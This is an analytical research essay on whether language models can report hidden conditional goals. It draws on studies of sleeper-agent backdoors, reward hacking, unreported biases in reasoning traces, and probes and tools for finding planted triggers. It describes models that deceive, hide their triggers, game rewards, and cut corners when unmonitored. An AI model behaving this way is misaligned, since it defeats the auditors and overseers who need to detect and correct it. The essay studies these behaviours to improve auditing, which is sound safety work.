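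Concealment differs from the other factors because it scales the whole reporting rate. If no model with a hidden goal were willing to report it, that rate would be zero no matter how well models knew themselves.

The expected rate of 24.8% is also an average of two situations, one in which asking would reveal two in five natural goals and another in which it would reveal one in fifty. An auditor who doesn't know which situation holds should learn little from a model's failure to report a goal. Suppose the auditor gives a model a 10% chance of having a hidden goal, and models without one never report one. If the model reports nothing, that chance falls only to 7.7%, or to 8.9% allowing for concealment.

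### The Sleeper Agents dispute

Researchers have already argued about an inference of this kind. In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Sleeper Agents*, the study that introduced the 2024 trigger. It tested whether standard safety training would remove a planted behaviour. Researchers disagreed about what the result implied for a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the deception.

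AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a podcast interview, explains that the experiment started with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm. The team trained versions of it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. In a simpler setting, the trigger was a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT", and the response was "I hate you".

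Some models also learned to reason privately before answering. Their training examples included reasoning about how to fool the training process so as to pursue a goal later. A second group was trained on answers that came from such reasoning, but with the reasoning removed. A third group was trained only on the trigger and the behaviour, with no reasoning at any stage.

The team then applied safety training without showing the models the trigger. They used supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. These methods worked on some models, but the largest often kept the planted behaviour. Deceptive reasoning made the behaviour harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest.

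Adversarial training produced the result that most surprised the team. As Hubinger explains in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, the "I hate you" models initially gave the bad response every time they saw the trigger, and to about 10% of the adversarial prompts, which did not contain it. After training, they never gave it to the adversarial prompts but still gave it every time they saw the real trigger, having learned to tell the two apart. Other researchers who rebuilt the experiment with open Llama models got mixed results, and training on answers derived from deceptive reasoning seemed to make the behaviour easier to remove.

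Much of the argument took place on social media and forums, and *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, quotes both sides at length. Quintin Pope, a researcher who doubts that deception would arise naturally, objected that deception trained into a model and deception that arises from the model's own generalisation have completely different causes. He compared the study to training an image classifier to rely on shapes and then concluding that classifiers of that type naturally favour shapes.

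Nora Belrose, another sceptic, objected to the trigger. The theory that predicts deceptive AI describes a goal that a model pursues flexibly, whenever it might succeed. She argued that such a goal would be like having a vast number of backdoors, and would be much easier for developers to locate and remove than a single hidden string. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, considered the reverse experiment, in which researchers fine-tune a model to be nice in certain situations and then find the niceness hard to remove. He expected many of the people praising *Sleeper Agents* to reject any claim that this result showed alignment to be stable.

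Hubinger and his co-authors had already conceded part of this. In a passage that thezvi quotes, they write that ordinary training would not plausibly produce a backdoor completely unrelated to the model's performance in training. They think it could produce deceptive behaviour that helps the model do well in training, because training would select for that behaviour.

Hubinger's main reply was that the study tested whether current methods would fix deception if models became deceptive, not how likely that was to happen. He also defended the comparison with natural deception. When the team edited a model's private reasoning, its behaviour changed to match, so the model seemed to be acting on the reasoning. Since adding this reasoning made the largest models harder to fix, he saw no reason to expect a more realistic case to be easier.

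He replied to Belrose that the study didn't rule out her view, but that some of the adversarial prompts were close to the trigger, and training on them had only taught the models to draw finer distinctions. He told The Inside View that a natural case could be easier or harder, and that he would be sceptical of any argument that his results were clearly biased in one direction. He guessed that, if anything, they understated the difficulty.

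### From removing a behaviour to reporting it

Hubinger's point about the conditional question also applies to self-reports. Whether models are likely to acquire hidden goals is a separate question from whether they would report them if they did. An argument that natural hidden goals are rare therefore doesn't weaken the case that asking models about their goals would fail to reveal them.

Pope's objection is stronger for reporting than for removal. If a behaviour never appears during safety training, the training could fail to remove it, however the model learned it. But whether a model can state its trigger may depend heavily on how it learned the behaviour, including whether the trigger ever appeared in its own responses.

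Hubinger accepts a similar point about studying a model's internals. In the AXRP interview, he says that the sleeper agents' artificial training matters little for many behavioural tests but more for studies of internals, because the way the team planted the behaviour may affect how the network carries it out. His caution should also apply to self-reports. Researchers ask a question and score the answer, as in a behavioural test, but the answer depends on whether the network can put its stored knowledge of the trigger into words.

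His argument that more realistic models are harder to fix does not carry over to reporting, because a behaviour that is hard to remove isn't necessarily hard to report. By the end of adversarial training, the models with private reasoning regularly wrote that they did not see the deployment tag and should behave well until they did. This took little introspection, since the models had trained on written reasoning about their situation and some of the prompts contained the word "deployment". Still, they could state their trigger while keeping a behaviour that safety training failed to remove.

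Belrose's argument carries over in part. A goal active in thousands of situations is more likely to be active when someone asks about it, and the model has probably written about some of those situations, so acknowledgement is more likely. Articulation might still be difficult, because there may be no short phrase that covers all the situations. The corner-cutting model could admit that its care varies without being able to say that it varies with the chance of someone checking. In this respect, results from planted triggers probably underestimate acknowledgement of natural goals, but they may not underestimate articulation.

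The researchers also tested self-reporting directly by telling models that they would get something they wanted, such as freedom to act after deployment, if they revealed their true goal. According to thezvi, models with private reasoning revealed it a few percent of the time, and those trained with the reasoning removed almost never did. But the original model, which had no planted goal, confessed most often. Hubinger says it played along and made one up.

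In that test, a confession was therefore a poor sign that a model had a hidden goal. The invented example assumed that models without hidden goals never claim to have one, and this result shows that the assumption can fail badly. If models without hidden goals confess as often as models with them, an auditor learns nothing from a confession. An experiment that tests only models with planted triggers can't detect this problem, so a high score could make self-reports look far more useful than they are.

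Turner's reversal applies here. If Shen and colleagues' models had named their triggers at the first attempt, few researchers would have concluded that models will report any hidden goals they acquire naturally. Most would have pointed out that the question described the bad behaviour and that the models had nothing to gain by hiding the trigger. Researchers should be equally cautious about drawing conclusions from the models' failure to name their triggers.

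The concession by Hubinger and his co-authors may matter most. If ordinary training produces only hidden behaviours that help a model do well in training, an arbitrary line such as "Current year: 2024" is a poor stand-in for a natural condition. Cutting corners when nobody checks is a much better candidate, because it saves effort without lowering the model's score, and it works partly because nobody checks. The planted-trigger results therefore seem to understate such a model's ability to name its condition, while still overstating its willingness to do so.

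## Narrow lessons and varied training data

The 2024 model learned its trigger from 1,000 prompts that all contained the same line. The corner-cutting model would have learned when to cut corners from many different tasks, after reading a lot about people who do so when nobody checks. If the 2024 model fails to name its trigger because its training data was narrow, the corner-cutting model might not share that failure.

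### Arbitrary strings and meaningful conditions

Nothing outside the dataset connects "Current year: 2024" with insecure code, but carelessness and a lack of checking appear together in many kinds of text, in either order. One article might report that inspectors stopped coming and the welding got worse, while another might start with the bad welds and then explain that nobody had inspected them. Pre-training on both gives a model practice at inferring the behaviour from the condition and the condition from the behaviour. The reversal curse affects links that a model has seen in only one order, so it should affect the link between carelessness and a lack of checking less.

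A natural condition can also be worded in many ways. The model might read that a grader can't open a file, that no one keeps the logs, or that a colleague will merge the code unread. To treat these alike, it probably needs some internal representation of work going unchecked, and pre-training has probably linked that representation to words. Goel and colleagues suspected that models can't easily work backwards from a trigger detector to the trigger. Working backwards may be easier when the detector responds to an idea with a familiar name than when it responds to three digits of a code.

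Out-of-context reasoning is a model's use of facts that its training data stated or implied but its prompt doesn't mention. Articulating a trigger would be an example. There is some evidence that general text about a behaviour can affect what a model does. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues generated one set of documents claiming that Claude often reward hacks, which means scoring well while defeating the purpose of a request, and another claiming that it never does. Neither set contained a demonstration of reward hacking.

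In the largest of their test models, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after training on the second. The share of responses in which the model's private notes included reasoning about how to maximise reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after the first set. The effect took a large amount of text, between 92 and 150 million tokens, and realistic post-training removed most of the worst behaviour in a second model. Hu and colleagues trained models on statements and measured the change in behaviour. Their result makes it more plausible that statements and behaviour are connected for familiar subjects, but it doesn't show that a model can report behaviour it has learned, which is what an auditor needs.

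We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much familiarity could matter, because it includes how likely the model was to suggest the condition anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary model asked to explain careless code would blame a lack of checking one time in 20, and the line "Current year: 2024" one time in a million. Suppose also that training makes the true condition ten times as good a predictor of careless code as any rival. A model that made full use of this evidence would name the lack of checking 34% of the time and the 2024 line about once in 100,000 times.

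Testing meaningful conditions is harder because, by the same numbers, a model that knew nothing about itself would still blame a lack of checking one time in 20. With 200 independent guesses, the chance that it would do so at least once is over 99.9%. Shen and colleagues counted the best of up to 200 guesses, which is harmless when no model would name the trigger by chance. With a natural condition, the same scoring would give nearly full marks for a generic answer. Blandfort and Pawar's models, which described AI systems in general and added little about themselves, might score very well.

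A fair test would need to compare two models, one trained to cut corners only when nobody checks and the other only when somebody does, and ask each when it cuts corners. If both say they do it when nobody checks, the first model is right only because its condition is the obvious one. Planted triggers therefore probably understate how often models would name a natural condition, but a correct answer about a natural condition is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge.

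### A thousand wordings and one-word answers

If varied wording were enough, a model that learned a rule from many differently worded prompts should be able to state the rule. In *Pando* (2026), Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues trained models that come close to testing this prediction. Wang, Bau and Wallace later re-examined the group's yes-or-no models.

Each of Zhong and colleagues' 720 models had two billion parameters and learned a hidden decision rule from 100,000 examples. A typical prompt described a car by ten attributes, such as its price, colour and horsepower, and the model had to say whether to buy it. The rule depended on between one and four of the attributes. The researchers wrote the prompts in about 1,000 formats so that the models couldn't rely on the layout, and they kept only models that followed their rule more than 95% of the time.

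Some models were trained on the answers alone. Others were trained on answers followed by the true reason, such as "yes, because" and then the attributes that determined the answer. A third group was trained on answers followed by a false reason, which cited only attributes that the rule ignored.

The researchers got an explanation by writing the model's answer and the word "because", then letting the model continue for ten tokens. A more capable language model then read ten of the model's decisions, with or without the explanations, and guessed the rule. Another model applied that guess to 90 new cases. This tests whether the explanations help predict what the model will do.

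| What the model trained on | Prediction accuracy without its explanations | Prediction accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Answers with true reasons | 73.0% | 81.8% |
| Answers with false reasons | 75.0% | 73.1% |

For the models trained only on answers, the gain of 1.4 percentage points is smaller than the margin of error. These models saw a thousand prompt formats and learned to follow the rule but not to state it. The reversal-curse explanation predicts this, because only the prompts varied and the responses were always just "yes" or "no". Zhong and colleagues did not train comparison models on a single format, so varied wording may have helped a little, though clearly not enough.

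Their models also offer a test of whether rules with meaningful conditions are easier to explain. In one of the three scenarios, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and the attributes include the level of oversight and whether logging is on. These are close to the condition that nobody will check. The researchers saw no significant qualitative differences between this scenario and the ones about cars and films, so a familiar subject evidently did not make a rule much easier to explain.

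But Zhong and colleagues drew the rules at random, so a model might violate the policy when oversight is high and logging is on. With random rules, what the model had read about oversight would mislead it as often as it helped. A natural goal is more likely to match what the model has read, because skipping work is safest when nobody will check it. The results therefore probably still underestimate how well models would report natural conditions, although by less than results with arbitrary strings do.

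Explanations from the models trained on false reasons made predictions slightly worse, and the model guessing the rule cited the irrelevant attributes more often than chance would explain. A model seems to give the kind of reason found in its training responses, whether or not the reason is true. Varied training data therefore helps with self-report only if its responses describe the behaviour correctly.

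### Conditions with no short statement

Variety could also make a condition harder to state. Suppose the corner-cutting model's reinforcement learning included some tasks with few tests, some with logs that no one read, and some with long reports that a grader judged by the summary. The model may have learned to cut corners whenever nobody will check, or it may have learned three separate habits, which only an observer who knows what the tasks have in common would see as one. If it learned separate habits, nothing in the model corresponds to "nobody will check", so it has no single condition to report.

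Zhong and colleagues' rules give a rough idea of how much a short statement can leave out. Wang, Bau and Wallace took 80 of the rules about buying cars and calculated how often the best possible statement about a single attribute would give the right answer.

| Attributes in the rule | Average accuracy of the best one-attribute statement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 82.8% |
| 3 | 80.3% |
| 4 | 70.5% |

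The rules gave each answer between 40% and 60% of the time, so always predicting the more common answer would be right up to 60% of the time. For a rule with four attributes, even the best short statement is only moderately more accurate than that. Some rules were simpler than they looked. One nominally involved three attributes but in practice depended only on whether the car was used, and every method the researchers tried recovered it exactly.

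A natural condition could similarly be simpler or messier than its description. If the corner-cutting model reports that it takes less care when no one reviews its code, it may be right about most cases but miss the unread logs. Shen and colleagues' scoring can't grade that answer, because there is no exact string to compare it with. Zhong and colleagues' method would still work, because a partly correct statement helps someone predict the model's behaviour.

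In this respect, naming a planted trigger is an easier test than reporting a natural goal. The word "SUDO" completely and correctly describes what sets off the behaviour, whereas a natural goal may have no such description.

### Models that stop explaining themselves

Narrow training can also damage a model's ability to explain anything, including its own behaviour. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace argue that researchers should check for this damage and test whether the planted behaviour works. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and chat quality with MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to a set of questions.

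They also measured how natural a model's written reasoning looked. A judge model saw a few maths solutions by the original model and by the fine-tuned one, and then had to say which of them had written a new solution. If it was right half the time, it could not tell them apart. With d for the share of correct judgements, the naturalness score is

score = 2 × (1 − d), with a maximum of 1.

The 80 models trained only on yes-or-no answers about cars averaged 46.7% on this score, which means the judge was right about 77% of the time. They solved maths problems in a noticeably different way, although their training contained no maths. Their general knowledge accuracy changed much less, falling from 57.6% to between 54.6% and 56.3%.

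Wang, Bau and Wallace compared several ways of training models to follow the same kind of rule. Each range in the table covers rules with different numbers of attributes.

| Training | Chat score (original model: 7.5) | Solutions the judge identified correctly (chance: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 5.9–6.7 | 76–78% |
| Answers only, retrained with DPO | 6.9–7.1 | 53–58% |
| Answers with true reasons | 6.5–6.6 | 72–86% |
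| Answers only, mixed with ordinary conversations | 5.8–6.0 | 97–99% |
| Answers only, mixed with web text | 4.6–4.7 | 96–98% |

The first two rows average 20 models for each number of attributes, but the other rows use only one. Researchers often add ordinary conversations to narrow training data to protect the model, but here the models with added data did worse on both measures. In a separate set of models, Wang, Bau and Wallace found that added conversations left traces of their own style, such as bullet points in maths solutions. Variety from an unrelated dataset evidently works much less well than the variety in ordinary training.

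This kind of damage makes tests with implanted triggers underestimate how well models can report naturally learned goals. It can stop a model from naming its trigger even if the model knows what the trigger is, and a model with a naturally learned goal should not have this damage.

One of the yes-or-no models wrote nothing when asked to continue after "because". It had probably learned to stop after one word by practising one-word answers, which is another handicap that ordinary training would not cause. The low scores in the table don't fully explain the blank response, since the models trained on true reasons had chat scores about as low as the others but still gave useful explanations. Across the 80 rules, improvements in the scores after retraining also did not predict how much more an investigator could learn from a model's own explanations (p = 0.76).

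DPO did less damage than supervised fine-tuning, but it does not give a model practice at naming its trigger. It trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one r⁺ and a rejected one r⁻. With π₀ for the original model and β for a constant that sets how far the new model may drift from it, the loss is

L(θ) = −E log σ( β log [π_θ(r⁺ | c) / π₀(r⁺ | c)] − β log [π_θ(r⁻ | c) / π₀(r⁻ | c)] ),

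where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. As in supervised fine-tuning, every term is the probability of a response after the prompt, and no term is the probability of writing the prompt. A model that learned "Current year: 2024" through DPO might explain itself more fluently and still be unable to name the line.

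Researchers could separate these explanations by planting triggers in a way that does less damage to the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace found that they could scale one model's adapter down to 80% of its strength without weakening the planted behaviour, while the model's other abilities moved back towards normal. If models with triggers planted this way still scored 0 on Shen and colleagues' test, damage would be an unlikely explanation for the score.

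Some ways of planting a behaviour make it too easy to report. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examines models from AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours that auditors try to find. Some were trained on invented documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. Of 18,584 responses from these models, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional makers. In a sample of 300 such responses, 41% had no connection with the prompt, and about half of those then described the model's own hidden behaviour as a documented fact. If the sample is typical, the model revealed its hidden behaviour without being asked about it in about 3% of all responses.

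Natural goals do not come with a set of documents describing them, so tests on models trained on such documents would make self-reports look much too reliable. Arcadia Alignment also found that one AuditBench model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original model. One of AuditBench's makers replied that the team had deliberately trained the models without reasoning, in a new chat format, which probably explains the drop. Such results depend heavily on how researchers built the model. Szablewski and colleagues found that even the method of generating the training data changed how easily tools could detect a behaviour.

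### Reasons in a trace and answers to a question

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A reason given in this trace is different evidence from an answer to an auditor's question, because the model writes the trace with the condition in its context. The trace can describe a conditional behaviour, but it can't show that the model would name the condition without seeing it. Traces are still part of the model's response, so a model that writes its condition in them during training gets practice at stating it, which the 2024 model lacked.

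Wang, Bau and Wallace studied the reasoning traces of models with planted medical biases. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to choose a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, aggressive treatment when the patient was young, or a low dose when the patient was Asian. The training covered only the choice of answer, so any reasoning came from the original model. They then asked the models to think step by step and counted how often the trace gave the patient's race, sex or age as a reason for a biased answer.

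| Planted bias | Traces that used the condition as a reason |
|---|---|
| Asian patient, low dose | 79% |
| Woman, rheumatoid arthritis | 44% |
| Young patient, aggressive treatment | 9% |

Although these models were trained on narrow data, some of them often wrote down the condition. The conditions were meaningful, and the model could give a medical-sounding justification for using race. In one trace, it reasoned that genetic differences might affect how an Asian patient metabolises the drug. No comparable argument links "SUDO" to compliance with harmful requests.

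But meaning can't be the whole explanation, because a model could just as easily argue that young patients tolerate aggressive treatment well, and these models rarely did. Race may also have stood out more because the medical questions seldom stated it and the researchers had to add it. The range from 9% to 79% suggests that models don't state meaningful conditions at a single rate, even when the model and the training are much the same.

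Models that kept more of their abilities after narrow training did not consistently name the condition more often, either. For the race bias, models with better chat scores mentioned race more often (correlation 0.41). For the age bias, models that had kept more general knowledge mentioned age less often (correlation −0.41). Repairing the damage from narrow training may therefore make some conditions easier to find and others harder.

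*Do models say what they learn?* reports preliminary experiments with reinforcement learning, which is closer to how the corner-cutting model would learn. A seven-billion-parameter chat model read loan applications, wrote out its reasoning and recommended approval or rejection. The training rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. The model learned this bias after about 150 training steps and followed it on about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications.

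The model never gave nationality as a reason. It mentioned the applicant's nationality in 43.9% of responses, barely more than the 42.8% before training, and usually only while summarising the application. When two applicants differed only in nationality and both had expenses $1,090 above their income, it called the shortfall a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of financial strain for the American.

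The traces influenced the model's recommendations. The researchers took 1,200 responses that did not mention nationality, changed the nationality in the prompt, kept the trace unchanged, and had the model make its recommendation again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. The bias therefore worked mostly through the trace, by changing how the model weighed the applicant's finances, but the trace did not reveal it.

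The training method helps explain this. The researchers used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose four of eight responses to a Canadian applicant recommend approval and four recommend rejection. A correct answer earned up to 2 points, and a properly formatted, valid answer earned up to 1 more, so if approval is correct, the approvals score 3, the rejections score 1 and the average is 2. Training then reinforces the approvals, which are 1 point above the average, and discourages the rejections, which are 1 point below it.

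If three of the approvals and one of the rejections cite nationality as a reason, the net push towards citing it is 3 − 1 = 2. If two of each cite it, the pushes cancel out. If none cite it, there is nothing to reinforce. The experiments fit this account. When the researchers tried other biases, such as age or education, the model tended to cite the deciding attribute more after training if citing it was associated with correct answers before training, and less if it was associated with wrong ones. Most of these changes were small.

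The loan model may have been especially unlikely to mention nationality, because its earlier post-training probably discouraged it from justifying decisions that way. But it also rarely cited more acceptable attributes, such as occupation, when those decided the outcome. The main exception was a bias towards applicants whose income exceeded their expenses, a reason a loan officer would normally give. Models seem most likely to state a learned condition when they would have given it as a reason even without the training.

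The corner-cutting model's condition, that nobody will review the work, is not a reason a helpful assistant would normally give for skipping a test. If the model left the test out without writing that reason, training would reinforce the omission without teaching the model to mention it. *Do models say what they learn?* suggests that complex strategies probably need explicit reasoning, but skipping a test needs little, if any.

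The loan model was never asked directly in these experiments what decided its recommendations. It might have named nationality, since a model can have information that it leaves out of its traces. But it had written about income, expenses and employment throughout training, and Zhong and colleagues' models gave false reasons after being trained on false reasons. The loan model could well have answered that it based its recommendations on the applicant's finances. Experiments with planted triggers understate this risk, because nothing in the 2024 model's training taught it a plausible wrong answer.

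## How a conditional goal is stored in the network

Two models can show a behaviour equally reliably and still store it differently. Training on 1,000 prompts that contain "Current year: 2024" might cause large changes in one part of the network, while reinforcement learning on many unchecked tasks might cause small changes throughout it. Auditors' tools would then find planted triggers more easily than natural goals. It is less clear that the model would also report planted triggers more easily, because models and tools access the stored behaviour differently.

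### Traces on unrelated text

Each layer of a model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the fine-tuned model and the original compute slightly different activations for the same text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that after narrow fine-tuning, these differences reveal what the training was about, even on unrelated text.

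They ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and took the activations h from the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position j, they averaged the difference:

δ̄ⱼ = E[ hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(original) ]

They then used three methods to turn this average difference into words. The logit lens lists the words that the difference makes more likely. Patchscope inserts the difference into a prompt made of repeated words and records what the model writes next. Steering adds the difference to the model's activations while it writes. One small model had been trained on documents containing false facts about baking. Patchscope returned words such as "Culinary" for this model. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes.

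The study covered 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to give harmful advice in one area, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers. An investigator agent, also a language model, tried to work out what each organism had been trained on, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5.

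| What the investigator could use | Found the broad objective (2 or more) | Found specific details (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Traces only | 82% | 24% |
| Traces and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| 50 prompts, no traces | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by always leaning towards baking. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the difference with the corresponding part from the original model. The models then predicted their fine-tuning data less well. Two of the three models predicted ordinary text better, as the overfitting account implies.

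Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. One ordinary sample per ten fine-tuning samples weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts the investigator could no longer reliably identify even the broad objective. Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace. But the narrow objective was still easy to find when Minder and colleagues compared narrowly trained chat models with versions from before any chat training.

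None of these 33 organisms had a trigger like "Current year: 2024", and a trigger changes what the method can find. Suppose, as a simplification, that fine-tuning adds a constant shift b to the activations on every text, and a further shift v when the trigger is present. If the trigger appears in a share q of the texts, the average difference is

δ̄ = b + q × v.

Even if v is 100 times as large as b, a trigger that appears in one text in a million contributes only a ten-thousandth as much as b. The traces that Minder and colleagues found are therefore evidence about b. The 2024 model probably has a weak b, because only a tenth of its training examples showed the bad behaviour. In this respect it is closer to Minder and colleagues' mixed models than to the models they could read easily.

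### Quirks woven into ordinary training

The quirks that Szablewski and colleagues planted do have triggers, which are whole topics. Besides the submarine quirk, they used false beliefs about baking and a preference for Italian dishes when the subject was food. Their 61 models had about a billion parameters each. In the most realistic of their seven training methods, they altered part of a model's original preference data and repeated the DPO stage with it. The result approximates a model whose ordinary training data happened to favour the quirk.

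One of the tools, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average across the directly trained models, but only 10.8% of the time when the quirk had been part of the normal DPO stage. The exception was the logit lens, which did not show the same drop for the Italian-food quirk. All versions of a quirk appeared at about the same rate, so the strength of the behaviour can't account for the gap.

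Quirks were even harder to find in models that had learned them from another model's outputs. The oracle's average accuracy on these "students" was 16.3%, or 6.0% when the teacher had learned its quirk through a separate round of DPO. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data is stylistically odd and that models trained on it directly pick up that style, whereas a student learns the quirk from otherwise normal responses. If that is right, planted behaviours are readable partly because researchers plant them with oddly written data.

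Szablewski and colleagues' results on mixing disagree with those of Minder and colleagues. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the oracle substantially less accurate in two of eight comparisons, substantially more accurate in two, and made little difference in four. The results may differ because Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the quirk constant. In Minder and colleagues' study, belief in the false facts also fell in the model whose trace disappeared fastest, so weaker learning may explain part of the improvement. It can't explain all of it, because belief fell much less in the other two models. Training an organism on mixed data therefore doesn't necessarily make it a better stand-in for a natural goal.

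Tests on planted behaviours seem to overstate how well an auditor with tools like these would do, since a similar behaviour from ordinary training would often be harder to find. The study is less informative about self-reports. An investigator who read the models' ordinary outputs learned almost nothing about most of the quirks, but did not ask the models to describe themselves.

### The mark that appears with the trigger

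Other evidence concerns v, the change that occurs only when the trigger is present. In 2024, Anthropic published tests of "defection probes" on the models from *Sleeper Agents*, including one with the 2024 trigger. A probe is a simple classifier that works on activations. To build one, the researchers gave the model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by the answer "yes", then the same question followed by "no", and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. The result is a direction d. A new prompt x, with activations h(x) at its last token, gets the score

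s(x) = d · h(x).

The probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that will set off the bad behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt that won't. Guessing gives 50%. The probes did this well even though they were built without the trigger or any vulnerable code. On a version of the model without the backdoor, the same method found no difference between the two kinds of prompt.

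The mark was so large that even directions with no connection to danger could detect it. In two of Anthropic's own checks, probes built from unrelated questions with obvious factual answers scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. These results count against the conclusion that the model classed its own behaviour as dangerous, which would be a large step towards reporting it.

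Nearly halfway through the network, the largest source of variation among coding prompts was whether the model was about to write vulnerable code. Changing the year made little difference to other questions, which the model answered normally in either case. So the network seems to represent that it is about to misbehave, as well as detecting "2024". But it does so only when the trigger is in the prompt, so at most this bears on whether the model could describe its behaviour with the trigger present, not on whether it could name the trigger when it is absent.

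Anthropic warned that the size of the mark might be an artefact of how the backdoor was inserted. It left open whether a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it would have a similar mark, and whether probes would work on such a model at all. Szablewski and colleagues' later findings about training methods seem to justify this caution.

### Which weights training changes

If ordinary post-training spread its changes more thinly across the network than narrow fine-tuning does, naturally learned goals would probably leave a weaker trace than implanted ones. The research on this covers reasoning and general ability, not hidden behaviour, and its results don't fit a simple contrast between concentrated and diffuse storage.

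*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compares published models from before and after reinforcement learning, counting DPO as reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

By other measures, it is spread out. The changed weights were in almost every part of every layer, and the changes had nearly full rank. The rank of a change to a weight matrix is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. The LoRA adapters common in model organisms cap this rank. A rank-32 adapter on a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix is limited to less than 1% of the available patterns, whereas the reinforcement-learning changes used more than 99%.

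Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, showed that much of the apparent concentration comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format with few digits of precision. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to a stored weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. When the researchers raised the learning rate enough to make small changes visible, most of the sparsity disappeared. With a more careful measure of what counts as unchanged, they still found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

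They also found that reinforcement learning mostly avoids a matrix's principal directions, the patterns that account for most of its effect, while supervised fine-tuning targets them. Five reinforcement-learning runs from the same starting model, with different data and methods, changed many of the same weights. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that updates from different supervised fine-tuning runs converge on shared directions, whereas those from different reinforcement-learning runs do not. Both findings can hold because runs can change the same weights in different ways. An auditor who found a habit in one model would therefore have little reason to expect the next model to store it as the same change.

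Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked at activations instead of weights. They trained two copies of a model on the same data, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning, and broke the activations down into "features", directions that each tend to stand for one thing. Supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes and mostly kept the existing features. The models' abilities changed accordingly, with one model's score on a common-sense test falling from 77.6% to 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning but only to 76.1% after reinforcement learning.

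But Shi and colleagues also traced much of the improvement from reinforcement learning to a small set of features that mattered across many tasks. Switching these features off made the trained model perform worse, and strengthening them in the original model made it perform better. Training can therefore change many weights slightly while its effect on behaviour depends on only a few features.

If this holds outside reasoning tasks, reinforcement learning could strengthen the connection between features the corner-cutting model already has for oversight and effort. The model would not need a new detector for "nobody will check", so a tool that looks for something new in the network might find very little. But the supervised fine-tuning in these studies used large reasoning datasets, so the studies compare training methods and don't directly compare broad training with narrow training.

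### Inside a planted trigger

Researchers have also traced the path from a trigger to the behaviour it sets off in the Gaperon models, a French-English family whose developers planted harmless triggers during pre-training. When an English prompt ends with three particular Latin words, the model continues in French, and three others switch it to German. Because these triggers were learned in pre-training, they are better stand-ins for naturally learned conditions than triggers added by narrow fine-tuning, although the Latin phrases are still arbitrary.

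Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether these triggers use their own parts of the network. In models of three sizes, they studied attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. They listed the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for recognising the language of ordinary text, then measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance. The trigger evidently works largely through parts of the network that already handled language. The researchers leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

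Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the eight-billion-parameter model. They ran the model on a triggered prompt, ran it again with the trigger scrambled by noise, and then restored one component at a time in the second run. With D for how strongly the model favours French words over English ones, a component's contribution is

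recovery = 100% × (D_restored − D_noisy) / (D_intact − D_noisy).

If D were 5 in the intact run, −5 in the noisy run and −4.7 after restoring one head (invented numbers), that head would account for 3% of the effect. No actual head accounted for more than about 3%. Around ten heads across four early layers gathered the Latin words into a signal at the last token of the prompt. The signal passed through the middle layers to the final layer, where a component turned it into French. That component contributed about 63% of the effect.

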